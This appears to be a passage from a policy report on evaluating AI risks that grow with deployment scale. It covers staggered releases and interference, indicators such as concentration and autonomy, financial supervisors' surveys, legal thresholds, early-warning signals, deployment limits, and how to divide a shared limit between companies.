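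Darius and colleagues describe an experiment by Larooij and Törnberg on a small social network with only AI users. The network had no algorithm recommending posts, but it still developed conflicting echo chambers and other problems familiar from real platforms. This is evidence that such problems don't require recommendation algorithms. It is weaker evidence that the simulation works for the same reasons as a real network, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave online and may have reproduced the pattern without the causes that produce it among people.

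A harder test is to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. OpenAI can do this when it replays conversations with a new model, because it later sees the real replies. Researchers could do the same for populations by simulating a new rule for trading agents, publishing the forecast and comparing it with what happens after the rule takes effect.

Both the German petrol stations and the pricing simulations showed higher prices with two or three sellers, which makes it more plausible that pricing systems can learn to keep prices high. But the stations used different software from the simulations and faced real customers, so their results don't confirm the simulated percentages.

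### Blaming one model for a collective harm

Researchers can measure a model's contribution to a simulated harm by replacing the model and rerunning the simulation. For a real market, they would need to find a similar one without that model.

Even a perfect comparison may not show how to divide responsibility for a harm. In the German markets with two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted the software, so removing either station's software would have removed the whole increase. If each station were held responsible for all the harm that removing its software would prevent, their shares would add up to 200% of the harm.

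The comparison is still useful because it shows what would happen if this developer changed this model while everyone else stayed the same. The result can change when another developer releases an update, so an evaluator should record which other systems were in the population.

### Releasing a system in stages

In a staggered release, the developer releases a system in some regions or to some users first, so evaluators can compare them with those still waiting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends widening field tests in steps, as in drug trials. Choosing the early groups at random makes them less likely to differ from the others at the start. Comparing the change in each group's outcomes, instead of their final level, also removes differences between groups that stay constant.

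The comparison is biased if one group's use affects the other, a problem that statisticians call interference. Suppose two regions each have a court office, like the one in the earlier example, that can handle 100 cases a week and receives 80. In the north, a company releases an AI tool for writing legal claims, which adds 15 cases a week. To relieve the northern office, the courts may move five of its cases to the south each week.

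| Situation | Time per case in the north | Time per case in the south | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 2 hours | 2 hours | none |
| Tool in the north, no cases moved | 8 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Tool in the north, five cases moved | 4 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Tool in both regions | 8 hours | 8 hours | none |

The comparison correctly estimates that releasing the tool everywhere adds six hours of delay if no cases move between regions. Moving five cases from the north to the south reduces the estimate to 1 hour 20 minutes, because it shortens the delay in the north and lengthens it in the south, which is the comparison group. Releasing the tool everywhere would still add six hours, since neither region would have spare capacity to take the other's cases.

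Interference can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, and an AI tool makes a user twice as likely to be hired as a non-user. If 100 people use it, about 18% of them get a job, compared with 9% of the others. If everyone uses it, 10% get a job, as before the tool existed. Weidinger and colleagues warn that widespread adoption may cancel an effect found in a small trial.

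The best remedy is to choose groups that have little effect on each other. For court delays, this means whole regions that don't share cases, rather than individual users within one region. For the finance agent, even separate regions would not be enough if the same bank served them all, because withdrawals in one region would use up cash that customers in another might need.

Evaluators can also measure interference by varying the share of people with access, for example by offering the system to 10% of people in some regions, 30% in others and 60% in the rest. If people without access do worse where more of their neighbours have it, the system is affecting non-users. Comparing whole regions would show how harm changes with scale. If institutions cope at 30% but not at 60%, the tipping threshold lies between the two. Evaluators should start with low shares and stop at the first signs of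 trouble, to avoid causing the failure they are trying to prevent.

Regions are scarce, however. With six, there are 20 ways to choose which three get the system first, so even if the system had no effect, there would be a one-in-20 chance that those three had the worst results. More regions would make the evidence stronger, but they would probably also be smaller and have more contact with one another.

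### Harms that take years to appear

A staggered release can reveal a harm only while some groups are still waiting for the system. To detect an effect on children's learning that takes two years to appear, a developer would have to withhold the system from some regions for at least two years. People there might use a competitor's system, which would make the regions more alike and hide part of the effect.

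Rapid growth makes the delay more harmful. If a harm takes two years to become visible among early users, and the number of users doubles every six months, there will be 16 times as many users by then. Weidinger and colleagues point out more generally that assessments after deployment can come too late to prevent harm or to stop people from becoming dependent on a harmful technology.

Early signals can save some of that time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites research on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. Posts don't reveal how many people a system has harmed, and finding a known problem in old posts is easier than recognising a new one. But if the number of users doubles every six months, acting six months earlier means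 acting when half as many people are using the system.

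## What would have to be measured

A threshold is only useful if someone knows how close a population of AI systems in actual use is to it. This requires deployment-scale indicators, which are quantities from real use that show that distance. Few of them come from testing a model, and no single organisation holds them all.

### Ten indicators

| Indicator | Definition or formula | Mechanism | Who holds the data | Blind spot |
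|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of use | Uses or decisions per day | Accumulation | Developer, or whoever runs the model | Trivial and grave uses count the same |
| Share of a market or function | Work the system handles ÷ all work of that kind | Shared failure, interaction | Developer and affected institutions together | A low national share can hide a high local one |
| Concentration | Sum of squared market shares | Shared failure | Vendors and their customers | Several vendors may resell one model |
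| Error correlation | Correlation between two systems' failures on the same cases | Shared failure | Anyone who can test all the systems | Cases outside the test |
| Simultaneity | Largest share of agents, or of the money they manage, that moves the same way within a set time | Interaction | Banks, exchanges, developers | Calm periods look safe |
| Contacts between agents | (average of c² ÷ average of c) − 1, where c is an agent's number of contacts | Spread | Operators of agents and networks | Accidental links and shared files |
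| Autonomy | Share of actions without human approval | Interaction, spread | Organisations that use agents | Approval without real checking |
| Speed of recovery | Time until a chosen share of copies has the repair | Shared failure, spread | Developer and operators | Copies that never report back |
| Ease of substitution | Share of work that can move to another system within a set time | Shared failure | Organisations that use the system | Everyone may plan to switch to the same alternative |
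| Spare capacity | Capacity − load under stress | Overload | Courts, banks, hospitals | Capacity can shrink in a crisis |

The contact formula gives the number of further agents a newly infected agent can reach, so it accounts for a few agents having far more contacts than the rest.

Most thresholds require only a few of the ten measurements. For the finance agent, these are its share of the bank's deposits, the fraction of that money it moves at once, and the bank's cash. Rough figures are enough if the threshold is far away. Suppose the measured share is 12%, and each of the three figures is wrong by a fifth in the dangerous direction. The agent then actually manages 14.4% of deposits and moves 72% of that, or £1.04 billion, and the bank has £1.2 billion of cash instead of £1.5 billion. The bank can still pay if other customers don't rush to withdraw their money too. With a measured share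 of 15%, the same errors would leave the bank about £100 million short, so the evaluator would need better data.

Ease of substitution is probably the indicator most likely to mislead. Suppose one model serves 60% of clinics, and each of those clinics has practised switching to a rival within an hour. If the rival has spare capacity for only 10% of all clinics, any one clinic can switch on its own, but only one in six can switch if the first model fails and they all try at once. Evaluators therefore have to compare the clinics' combined plans with the rival's spare capacity, which no clinic can do alone.

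Official figures on autonomy can also be too reassuring. An agent that needs approval for every action officially has zero autonomy. But suppose it proposes 1,000 actions a day, 50 of them are wrong, and hurried reviewers catch only 15 of those, so the other 35 go ahead. An employer can measure this by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop.

Speed of recovery should be measured as the time until enough copies have the repair to stop the failure from spreading, not the time until the developer publishes it. For example, if a failure has a reproduction number of 4, three-quarters of copies need to be immune.

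### Concentration, and how it hides

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, H, is 1 for a monopoly and 1/n for n vendors of equal size, so 1/H is the number of equal-sized vendors that would be just as concentrated. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when H is above 0.18 (1,800 on their scale, which multiplies H by 10,000).

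In a hypothetical market, five vendors sell triage software to hospitals. The vendors with 30%, 20% and 15% of the market all resell the same model, and the other two each use a different model. The two most popular models run on the same cloud provider.

| Level | Shares | H | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% | 0.225 | 4.4 |
| Models | 65%, 25%, 10% | 0.495 | 2.0 |
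| Cloud providers | 90%, 10% | 0.82 | 1.2 |

When two vendors with shares a and b use the same model, the index for vendors understates the concentration of models by 2ab, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount. The index can overstate concentration only if a vendor divides its customers among several models.

The right level to measure depends on the shock. A vendor's bankruptcy affects at most 30% of these hospitals, a bad model update up to 65%, and a cloud outage up to 90%. An evaluator who knows only the vendors' market shares can't calculate the last two figures.

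Even the index for models treats different models as independent. If their failures have correlation ρ, the market is worth

1 ÷ (H + ρ(1 − H))

independent models, which extends the effective-number formula to unequal shares. With the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured between models' errors of judgement, the three models above are worth about 1.4 instead of 2.0.

### What financial supervisors already count

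Financial authorities have done more of this counting than most. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) drew on a survey of its members, which are mostly central banks, regulators and finance ministries. A large majority of those that replied collect data on AI adoption, but fewer than half do so every year, and none do so more often.

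The Board's proposed indicators fall into three main groups for this purpose:

- For adoption, authorities could keep inventories of AI uses by activity, type of AI and importance. Where that is too hard, they could fall back on patents, job advertisements and research spending.
- For dependence on suppliers, they could count the critical services that rest on one provider, estimate the time and cost of switching, and work out what share of the sector's assets belongs to firms that need outside AI for critical operations.
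- For herding, they could count how many institutions use each pre-trained model, find out how autonomous the models are in important markets, and look for statistical links between AI adoption and price swings.

The indicators for herding are all indirect. The Financial Stability Board acknowledges that neither direct measures of interactions between AI models nor stress-test results are available. Supervisors can therefore count some of the conditions for shared failure, but they have little evidence of how strongly agents react to one another, which is the λ in Nagaraj and Lee's social multiplier.

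Outages offer one way round this, because what changes when a system is unavailable shows what people were using it for. The Board cites a working paper that found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. An evaluator could study payments or hospital waiting times in the same way. This measures dependence on a service, but not how its users would behave in a crash.

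Inconsistent definitions also make banks' dependence on suppliers hard to measure. Some banks report a model they bought and modified as third-party, while others report it as their own. If a bank has 100 systems, of which 39 were bought and left unmodified and another 20 were bought and modified, it could report its dependence on suppliers as 39% or 59%.

### The British survey

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run one of the most detailed surveys. Its fourth edition is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, October 2026). The table combines figures from *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (DIGIT, 2026) and *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026).

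| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of the systems that matter most to firms | not given | 35% | 53% |

Different firms answered each time, so the regulators advise against close comparison. Of the 196 firms in the latest survey, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. Of those, 80% had deployed agents, 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which could start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, to trade, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

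This is good evidence that autonomous agents were still rare inside British financial firms. But 2% of 105 is about two firms, and even if the 105 were a random sample, the true share could be as high as 7%. The figure is also a share of firms, not of agents or money, and one very large bank could matter more than 50 small ones. Wraight reports that ten firms accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey.

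A more basic limit is that the survey covers only the firms' own agents. The finance agent in the running example belongs to the bank's customers, so a bank could truthfully report that it had no autonomous agents on the day its customers' agents withdrew all its cash.

Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Many firms therefore may not know which model a product runs on or when it changes, so a survey of customers could miss models that they share.

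The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. The Herfindahl index could therefore be anywhere from about 0.21, if the three were equal in size and had many tiny rivals, to 0.62, if one provider held nearly all of that share. The 79% figure also gives a contract for a minor tool the same weight as one for the payment system.

Surveys of model use have a similar problem. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Many firms use more than one provider, so these percentages are not market shares, and squaring them to measure concentration would be meaningless. At least 33% of firms used both OpenAI and Google (76 + 57 − 100), but the percentages don't show whether those firms could move their work from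 one to the other.

The Treasury has also begun to designate critical third parties, which it had not yet done in April 2026. Wraight reports that it has designated four cloud providers: the relevant arms of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Regulators were due to start overseeing them in July. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer AI models through their clouds, so this oversight may give regulators some information about models, but it doesn't cover developers that sell directly to banks.

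### Thresholds in law

Some laws and banking rules already use scale to decide who has extra duties.

| Number | What it triggers | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 calculations in training (EU AI Act) | The law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | It covered only a handful of models when the Act passed |
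| 10,000 registered business users in the EU (AI Act, Annex XIII) | The law presumes a high impact on the EU market, one of seven criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model | The Act gives no calculation. The Digital Markets Act already used the same number of business users |
| 45 million monthly users in the EU (Digital Services Act) | Once the Commission designates the platform or search engine, it needs yearly risk assessments, outside audits and data access for researchers | About a tenth of the EU's population |
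| 130 points (global rules for systemically important banks) | Extra capital of at least 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets | Gaps between clusters of banks' scores, plus supervisors' judgement |

Reaching 10,000 business users is one of several criteria for placing a model under the strictest rules, and does not automatically do so. The other criteria are the model's size, training data, computation, range of inputs and outputs, test results and number of registered end users. Hacker and colleagues argue that these criteria still reflect the Act's focus on the most advanced models. They think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better.

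The compute figure has also become outdated quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice for AI developers, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years, and suggested that the Commission explore thresholds based on other factors, such as capabilities. Deployment scale plays a small role in the code. Developers that sign it promise to run extra, lighter tests at trigger points they choose themselves, which can include wider user access.

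The AI Act's compute and reach figures appear to be unchanged by the EU's June 2026 amendments. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* lists the main changes as later deadlines for some duties, simpler rules for smaller organisations and wider restrictions on harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes, none of which alters either figure. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the amendments as keeping the law's main provisions.

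None of the three EU numbers is a tipping threshold. If each user of the finance agent kept £6,000 at the invented bank, the agent would reach 25% of deposits with about 417,000 users, less than a hundredth of 45 million. A puzzle app could have 45 million users without endangering anyone's savings. Counting business users is no better if the law counts only direct customers, because a developer that sold to 50 software companies, each supplying 1,000 hospitals, would have only 50 business users. Limits on reach are easy to apply, so it is sensible to use them to decide whom to examine first.

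The system for scoring banks comes closer to what an evaluator of AI would want, because it combines several indicators. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, gives equal weight to five categories: size, links to other financial institutions, how hard the bank would be to replace, complexity and cross-border activity. In each category, a bank's score is its share of the total for a sample of large banks, in hundredths of a percentage point. If a bank has 2%, 1%, 3%, 0.5% and 1% of the five totals, its average is 1.5%, or 150 points. That puts it in the lowest group, which must hold 1% of extra capital. Banks with higher scores must hold more.

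A similar score for AI models could combine how much each model is used, how much critical services depend on it and how hard it would be to replace. Like Mehta's reach factor, the score would be relative, so it could rank models but not show whether the whole system had become more fragile.

### What AI companies publish

AI companies publish more about how many people use their products than about who depends on them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, reported about 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. It also sorted a sample of messages by topic and purpose. The study covered consumer accounts but not business products or the API, which a clinic or bank would normally use to build on a model.

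Anthropic's Economic Index covers some business use. It reports which work tasks people bring to Claude, how use varies between countries, and how often people hand over a whole task instead of working through it with the model, but it mostly gives shares rather than totals. If 3% of conversations concerned some medical task, that could mean 30,000 conversations a day or 3 million, and the expected number of failures would differ by a factor of 100.

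The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, above the Act's threshold of 45 million.

Companies rarely publish the number of agents running at once, the share of actions that nobody approves, their customers in each critical sector, or how long old versions stay in use after an update. Some of this is commercially sensitive, and some of it would help attackers choose a target. A company may also not have all of this information. For example, a developer that sells access to its model sees requests from a software vendor, but not necessarily which hospital sent them.

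### Early-warning signals

Even when nobody can calculate a tipping threshold, slower recovery from small disturbances may show that it is near, because many systems recover more slowly as they approach one. Suppose a worrying headline leads customers to withdraw an extra £10 million from a bank in one day, and each day's extra withdrawals prompt more the next day that are φ times as large. If φ is 0.5, the daily extra falls below £1 million after four days. If φ is 0.9, that takes 22 days, and if φ is 1, the extra withdrawals never die down.

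Two other signs follow from the same arithmetic. As φ rises, each day's withdrawals resemble the previous day's more closely, because φ is the correlation between them. Withdrawals also vary more, because random daily disturbances produce a variance proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − φ²), which roughly quadruples as φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

Incident records can also give a useful warning about failures that spread between agents, even if every outbreak has died out, provided the records include the small ones. If the average outbreak grows from two agents to five, R has risen from 0.5 to 0.8.

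The best field test comes from ecology. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and watched a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (Guttal et al., 2016) examined five American and European stock indices before major crashes and found no slowing of recovery, although prices did become more variable. The paper suggests that a large random shock can cause a crash even when the market is far from a tipping threshold, in which case there is no approach to the threshold to detect.

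There are at least two more ways for the signals to fail:

- Some thresholds are cliffs. The invented bank pays every withdrawal on time until its cash runs out, so nothing slows down beforehand. The court office is different, because its delays grow long before it reaches capacity.
- The data may arrive too slowly. To tell a φ of 0.8 from a φ of 0.9 with reasonable confidence, an evaluator needs about 220 days of daily figures for each. If use doubles every six months, the system will have changed before the first period ends.

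An operator could save time by causing small disturbances on purpose, such as pausing a random 1% of trading agents for ten minutes each month and measuring how long the market takes to settle. The operator would still learn little about how the market would behave in a crisis.

### Sharing numbers without revealing them

Much of the missing data already exists, but it is held by separate organisations that have good reasons not to share it. The simplest solution is to let a supervisor collect it in confidence. For the finance agent, the developer would report how much money the agent manages at each bank, the bank would report its cash, and the supervisor would tell both only whether they had passed.

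Cryptography can sometimes make even that unnecessary. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2012) show in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* how firms can calculate totals, correlations and Herfindahl indices without disclosing their own figures to anyone. A basic version works like this for three AI vendors that handle 30, 50 and 20 million decisions:

1. Each vendor splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others.
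2. Each vendor adds up the three pieces it now holds and publishes the result. The three results add up to 100 million, the size of the market.
3. Each vendor privately works out its own share and squares it, and the vendors repeat the procedure with the squares. The total is 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.38, the Herfindahl index.

The method doesn't stop a vendor from lying about its number, and with only three participants, two could collude to work out the third's number. It also wouldn't detect that vendors use the same model unless they first calculated a separate total for each model. Even so, it weakens the argument that commercial secrecy makes an index of concentration impossible.

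### Models that nobody can count

None of this works for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can count downloads, but one download may serve a million people or never be used, and automated systems download the same files repeatedly.

Asking users is easier. In the Cambridge survey, 15% of financial firms used models from DeepSeek, which publishes open weights, although some may use the company's online service instead of their own copy. Surveys also can't count customers who don't know which model is inside a product, or criminals, who won't answer.

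The number of organisations that run a certain model can be estimated from two incomplete lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose a scan of the internet finds 400 organisations that run the model, a survey finds 300, and 60 appear on both lists. The survey found 15% of the organisations on the scan's list (60 ÷ 400). If it also found 15% of all the organisations that run the model, the total is 300 ÷ 0.15 = 2,000. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make an organisation more or less likely to be on the other. Organisations that hide from scans probably ignore surveys too, which would make the true number higher.

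An evaluator can sometimes assess a tipping threshold without counting deployments. A bank can measure how fast deposits leave, and a court can count the claims it receives, even if they don't know which models are responsible.

### When an indicator becomes a rule

People change their behaviour once a number has consequences. Several studies of the bank scores found that some large banks cut back certain activities at year-end, when supervisors took the figures for the scores, and expanded them again afterwards. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead.

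AI companies would have similar opportunities. A developer near a limit on market share could sell the same model under two names, or through resellers that count as separate vendors. One near a limit on registered business users could let customers share accounts. A firm with a limit on autonomy could have an employee approve the system's actions without reviewing them. Each of these would improve the indicator without reducing the risk, and using resellers would raise the risk by making shared models harder to trace.

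The best protection is to get each figure from two parties with different interests. If a developer reports that its model handles 20% of hospital triage and the supervisor estimates 35% from the hospitals' own records, the supervisor can investigate the discrepancy. Averaging measurements over time and taking them on unannounced dates makes temporary changes less useful, and defining a model by its weights instead of its brand name closes the simplest loophole. A supervisor can also track some indicators that carry no penalty, such as waiting times or the size of small outbreaks, because nobody gains by distorting them.

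## Judging a model whose risk depends on scale

To turn good measurements into a verdict that other people can act on, an evaluator has to state how much use the verdict covers. A plain "safe" or "unsafe" is not enough for the finance agent, because it is harmless to the invented bank at one share of deposits and dangerous at another.

### Choosing a method

Stress tests, epidemiological thresholds and ecosystem-level evaluation answer different questions.

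| | Stress test | Epidemiological threshold | Ecosystem-level evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an institution cope if many systems act or fail at once? | Will a failure die out or spread? | How do these systems, people and institutions behave together? |
| Data needed | The institution's reserves, the systems' share of its work, and how they act in a crisis | Contacts between systems, chance of transmission, time to recovery | Several systems tested or run together, or regions with different levels of use |
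| Result | The largest share the institution can withstand in a given scenario | The level of adoption at which the reproduction number reaches 1 | Joint failure rates, or two scales between which behaviour changes |
| Mechanism it suits | Overload, and the consequences of shared failure | Spread | Interaction, and the similarities that cause shared failure |
| How it usually fails | The scenario is too mild or leaves out a reaction | Nobody counted some of the contacts, or an average hides one very infectious attack | The test population differs from the real one |

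Estimating harm from accumulation requires none of the three methods, since the expected harm is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. For the other mechanisms, a reverse stress test is usually the best place to start because it needs the least data. Population experiments cost more and are harder to interpret, so they make most sense when nobody can specify in advance how the systems will react to one another.

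Some systems need more than one method, and the results come in different units. Suppose the finance agent also exchanges files with other people's agents, as in the adoption example, where a failure can spread once more than 250,000 of a million people use the agent. In the stress test with a false report and a second headline, the bank ran out of cash when the agent managed 10.7% of deposits. If each user keeps £6,000 at the bank, that is about 179,000 users, so the bank would fail at a lower level of adoption than the one at which failures can spread widely between agents. Better protection against malicious files would not raise the safe number of users unless someone also fixed the bank's cash shortage.

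### A verdict with a deployment limit

A deployment limit is the scale, and the conditions of use, up to which an evaluator's finding of safety holds. For the finance agent, the verdict could look like this:

| Part of the verdict | Finance agent |
|---|---|
| Scale tested | 5% to 15% of the bank's deposits, by calculation |
| Conditions assumed | The bank has £1.5 billion of cash, the agent moves at most 60% of the money it manages, other customers withdraw 6% of deposits, and no other agent reacts to the same headline |
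| Indicator to watch | The agent's share of deposits, which the developer and the bank each report every month |
| Safety margin | The developer acts at 5.4%, although the bank would still pass the test at 7.1% |
| Action at the limit | The agent takes no new customers at this bank until a new test, or it spreads large transfers over several days |

The safety margin allows for errors in the measurement and for growth while the developer is reacting. Suppose the true share could be 10% higher than the measured one, use grows by 10% a month, and it takes two months for a halt to have any effect. The bank just passes the test when the agent manages 7.14% of deposits, so the developer has to act when the measured share reaches

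7.14% ÷ 1.1 ÷ 1.1² ≈ 5.4%.

If the halt took six months, the developer would have to act at 3.7%. A developer that could stop new sign-ups within a day could wait until 6.5%, which gives developers a commercial reason to make sign-ups quick to stop. Slower growth would also raise the limit, to 5.9% if a speed cap of the kind Mehta proposes held growth to 5% a month.

The largest share at which an agent passes depends on conditions that can change. If the bank's cash fell by a fifth, to £1.2 billion, this limit would fall by half, from 7.1% to 3.6%. An agent whose share had stayed at 5% all year would then be over the limit. The chance of an attack may also change. Nagaraj and Lee show that a larger fleet on one model becomes a more attractive target when the attacker's reward grows with the size of the fleet and the cost of the attack does not.

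The right action depends on whether the harm can be undone. A review is enough if the worst result is a longer queue at a court office, but it may come too late if the harm is irreversible. If reviewers can't intercept the harmful action, developers have to build a limit into the system beforehand, such as a cap on the number of accounts the agent can connect to.

A plain pass would still apply as the agent's share of deposits grew from 5% to 12%, the level at which the bank runs out of money in the stress test. A plain fail would take the agent away from people who could use it safely at 5%. But a pass-or-fail verdict is still better when a single use, such as help with a biological weapon, can cause the worst harm. It is also harder to weaken, because there is no limit that a developer can argue to raise by one more percentage point.

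### What current safety frameworks contain

Among current rules, the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to setting a deployment limit. Before releasing one of the most advanced models, a developer that has signed the code must explain in a report why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it used, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, or if people's use of the model changes materially, the developer must update the report. If the risks become unacceptable, it may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

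A developer could put a complete deployment limit into such a report by naming 5.4% of a bank's deposits as one of the conditions, but the code does not require a number. It requires developers to define risk tiers by what the model can do and lets them add other measures. The number of users appears only in a long list of possible sources of risk. That list also includes interactions with other AI systems, but the code gives developers no right to see their rivals' figures.

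METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for a company policy written to fit the code. One of the template's tiers for hacking begins when a model can solve, half the time, challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. That threshold is the same for a model with a thousand users and one with a billion. The template also mentions "aggregate" risk, but it uses the word for all the types of risk from one model taken together, not the combined effect of many deployments.

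A limit on total risk can imply a limit on scale. As an example of a developer's risk tolerance, METR cites a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If each use had an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so, the developer could allow about 105 billion uses a year, or 290 million a day. A chance that small is hard to estimate, but a developer that adopts such a tolerance has accepted that the number of uses matters.

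Companies' policies appear to have the same gap. Mehta describes the published policies of Anthropic and OpenAI as setting thresholds for individual deployments. System cards, the documents developers publish with new models, don't fill the gap, because most of their test results concern one reply or task at a time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it or users' behaviour changes. It proposes that every finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. Adding the scale of use to those assumptions would produce a deployment limit. But the proposed audits each cover only one company, so an auditor couldn't tell how much of a shared limit its competitors had already used.

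### Two agents under one limit

Suppose two companies sell finance agents built on the same model, and each agent manages 15% of the invented bank's deposits. In the simplest version of the example, where other customers stay calm, the limit is 25%, so each agent is well below it. But both agents react to the same headline and withdraw 60% of the £3 billion they manage together. The withdrawals total £1.8 billion, which is £300 million more than the bank has.

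An evaluator who tested either agent alone would be right to pass it. Neither company can see the problem in its own data, so someone else has to decide how to divide the limit. There are at least four ways to do so:

- Last entrant stops: the company that arrived first keeps its customers, and the newer one may use only what is left.
- Equal cuts: both companies give up the same number of percentage points.
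- Cuts by marginal contribution: each company's cut is proportional to how much one more percentage point of its business would add to withdrawals.
- Auctioned permits: the supervisor sells permits for £1.5 billion of withdrawals, and each company must hold enough to cover what its agent would move in a crisis.

If the agents behave identically, the choice is mostly about fairness. The first rule leaves the older company with 15% and the newer one with 10%, while equal cuts and cuts by marginal contribution both leave each company with 12.5%. In an auction, the company that earns more per customer would get the larger share.

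The rules differ more if the agents behave differently. This can happen even when they run on the same model, because each company writes its own instructions. Suppose the older agent moves 80% of its customers' money when the headline appears and the newer one moves 40%. They still withdraw £1.8 billion in total (£1.2 billion and £0.6 billion). The table shows what each rule would do, assuming both companies earn the same profit per pound they manage.

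| Rule | Older agent's share | Newer agent's share | Deposits the agents must give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last entrant stops | 15% | 7.5% | £750 million |
| Equal cuts | 12.5% | 12.5% | £500 million |
| Marginal contribution | 12% | 13.5% | £450 million |
| Auctioned permits | 11.25% | 15% | £375 million |

Each rule in the table reduces withdrawals to exactly £1.5 billion, though a real supervisor would leave a margin. Stopping the last entrant is the simplest rule, and companies can see in advance how it applies to them. But here it protects the more dangerous agent and displaces twice as many deposits as the auction. It also gives every company a reason to grow as fast as possible before the limit is reached.

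Equal cuts can be made without knowing how the agents behave, which makes them useful in an emergency. They work badly when companies differ greatly in size. If a third agent with 1% of deposits joined two that had 15% each, splitting a 6-point cut equally would take 2 points from each, twice what the third agent has. Cutting every share by the same proportion would avoid this.

The auction displaces the fewest deposits because a permit is worth more to the company whose agent withdraws a smaller share of the deposits it manages. A permit for £1 of withdrawals lets the newer company manage £2.50 and the older one £1.25, so the newer company can pay twice as much for it. But with only two bidders, one could shut the other out by buying more permits than it needs, so the supervisor would have to cap how many each can hold.

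Cuts by marginal contribution are probably best for two or three companies. They require someone to test how each agent behaves in a crisis, which a supervisor needs to know anyway. The test has to measure withdrawals rather than the shortfall, because removing either agent would eliminate the whole shortfall.

Both companies could also keep every customer and still meet the limit if the older one changed its agent to move 60% of the money instead of 80%, which would reduce total withdrawals to £1.5 billion. The older company would have a reason to make this change under a limit on withdrawals but not under a limit on market share, so the supervisor should state the shared limit in withdrawals whichever rule it uses.

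### Why companies may not hold back by themselves

Without a supervisor, the companies would have to agree on cuts themselves. Each would prefer the other to make them, because the company that cuts loses business while both benefit if the bank survives. Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that when agents can infect one another, organisations that decide for themselves spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall grows the further a failure can spread.

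A known threshold can change this. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes a climate change experiment with 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15.

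The threshold averaged 150 chips, but only 100 cheap chips were available. Splitting the 150 chips equally would have cost each player €6, much less than the €15 at stake. The players first made non-binding announcements of what they meant to contribute, then made their real decisions. Barrett and Dannenberg ran five versions of the game, with ten groups in each. In four of the versions, the players knew only the range in which the threshold lay.

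| Threshold | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the range was 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Every group suffered the loss when the range was only ten chips wider.

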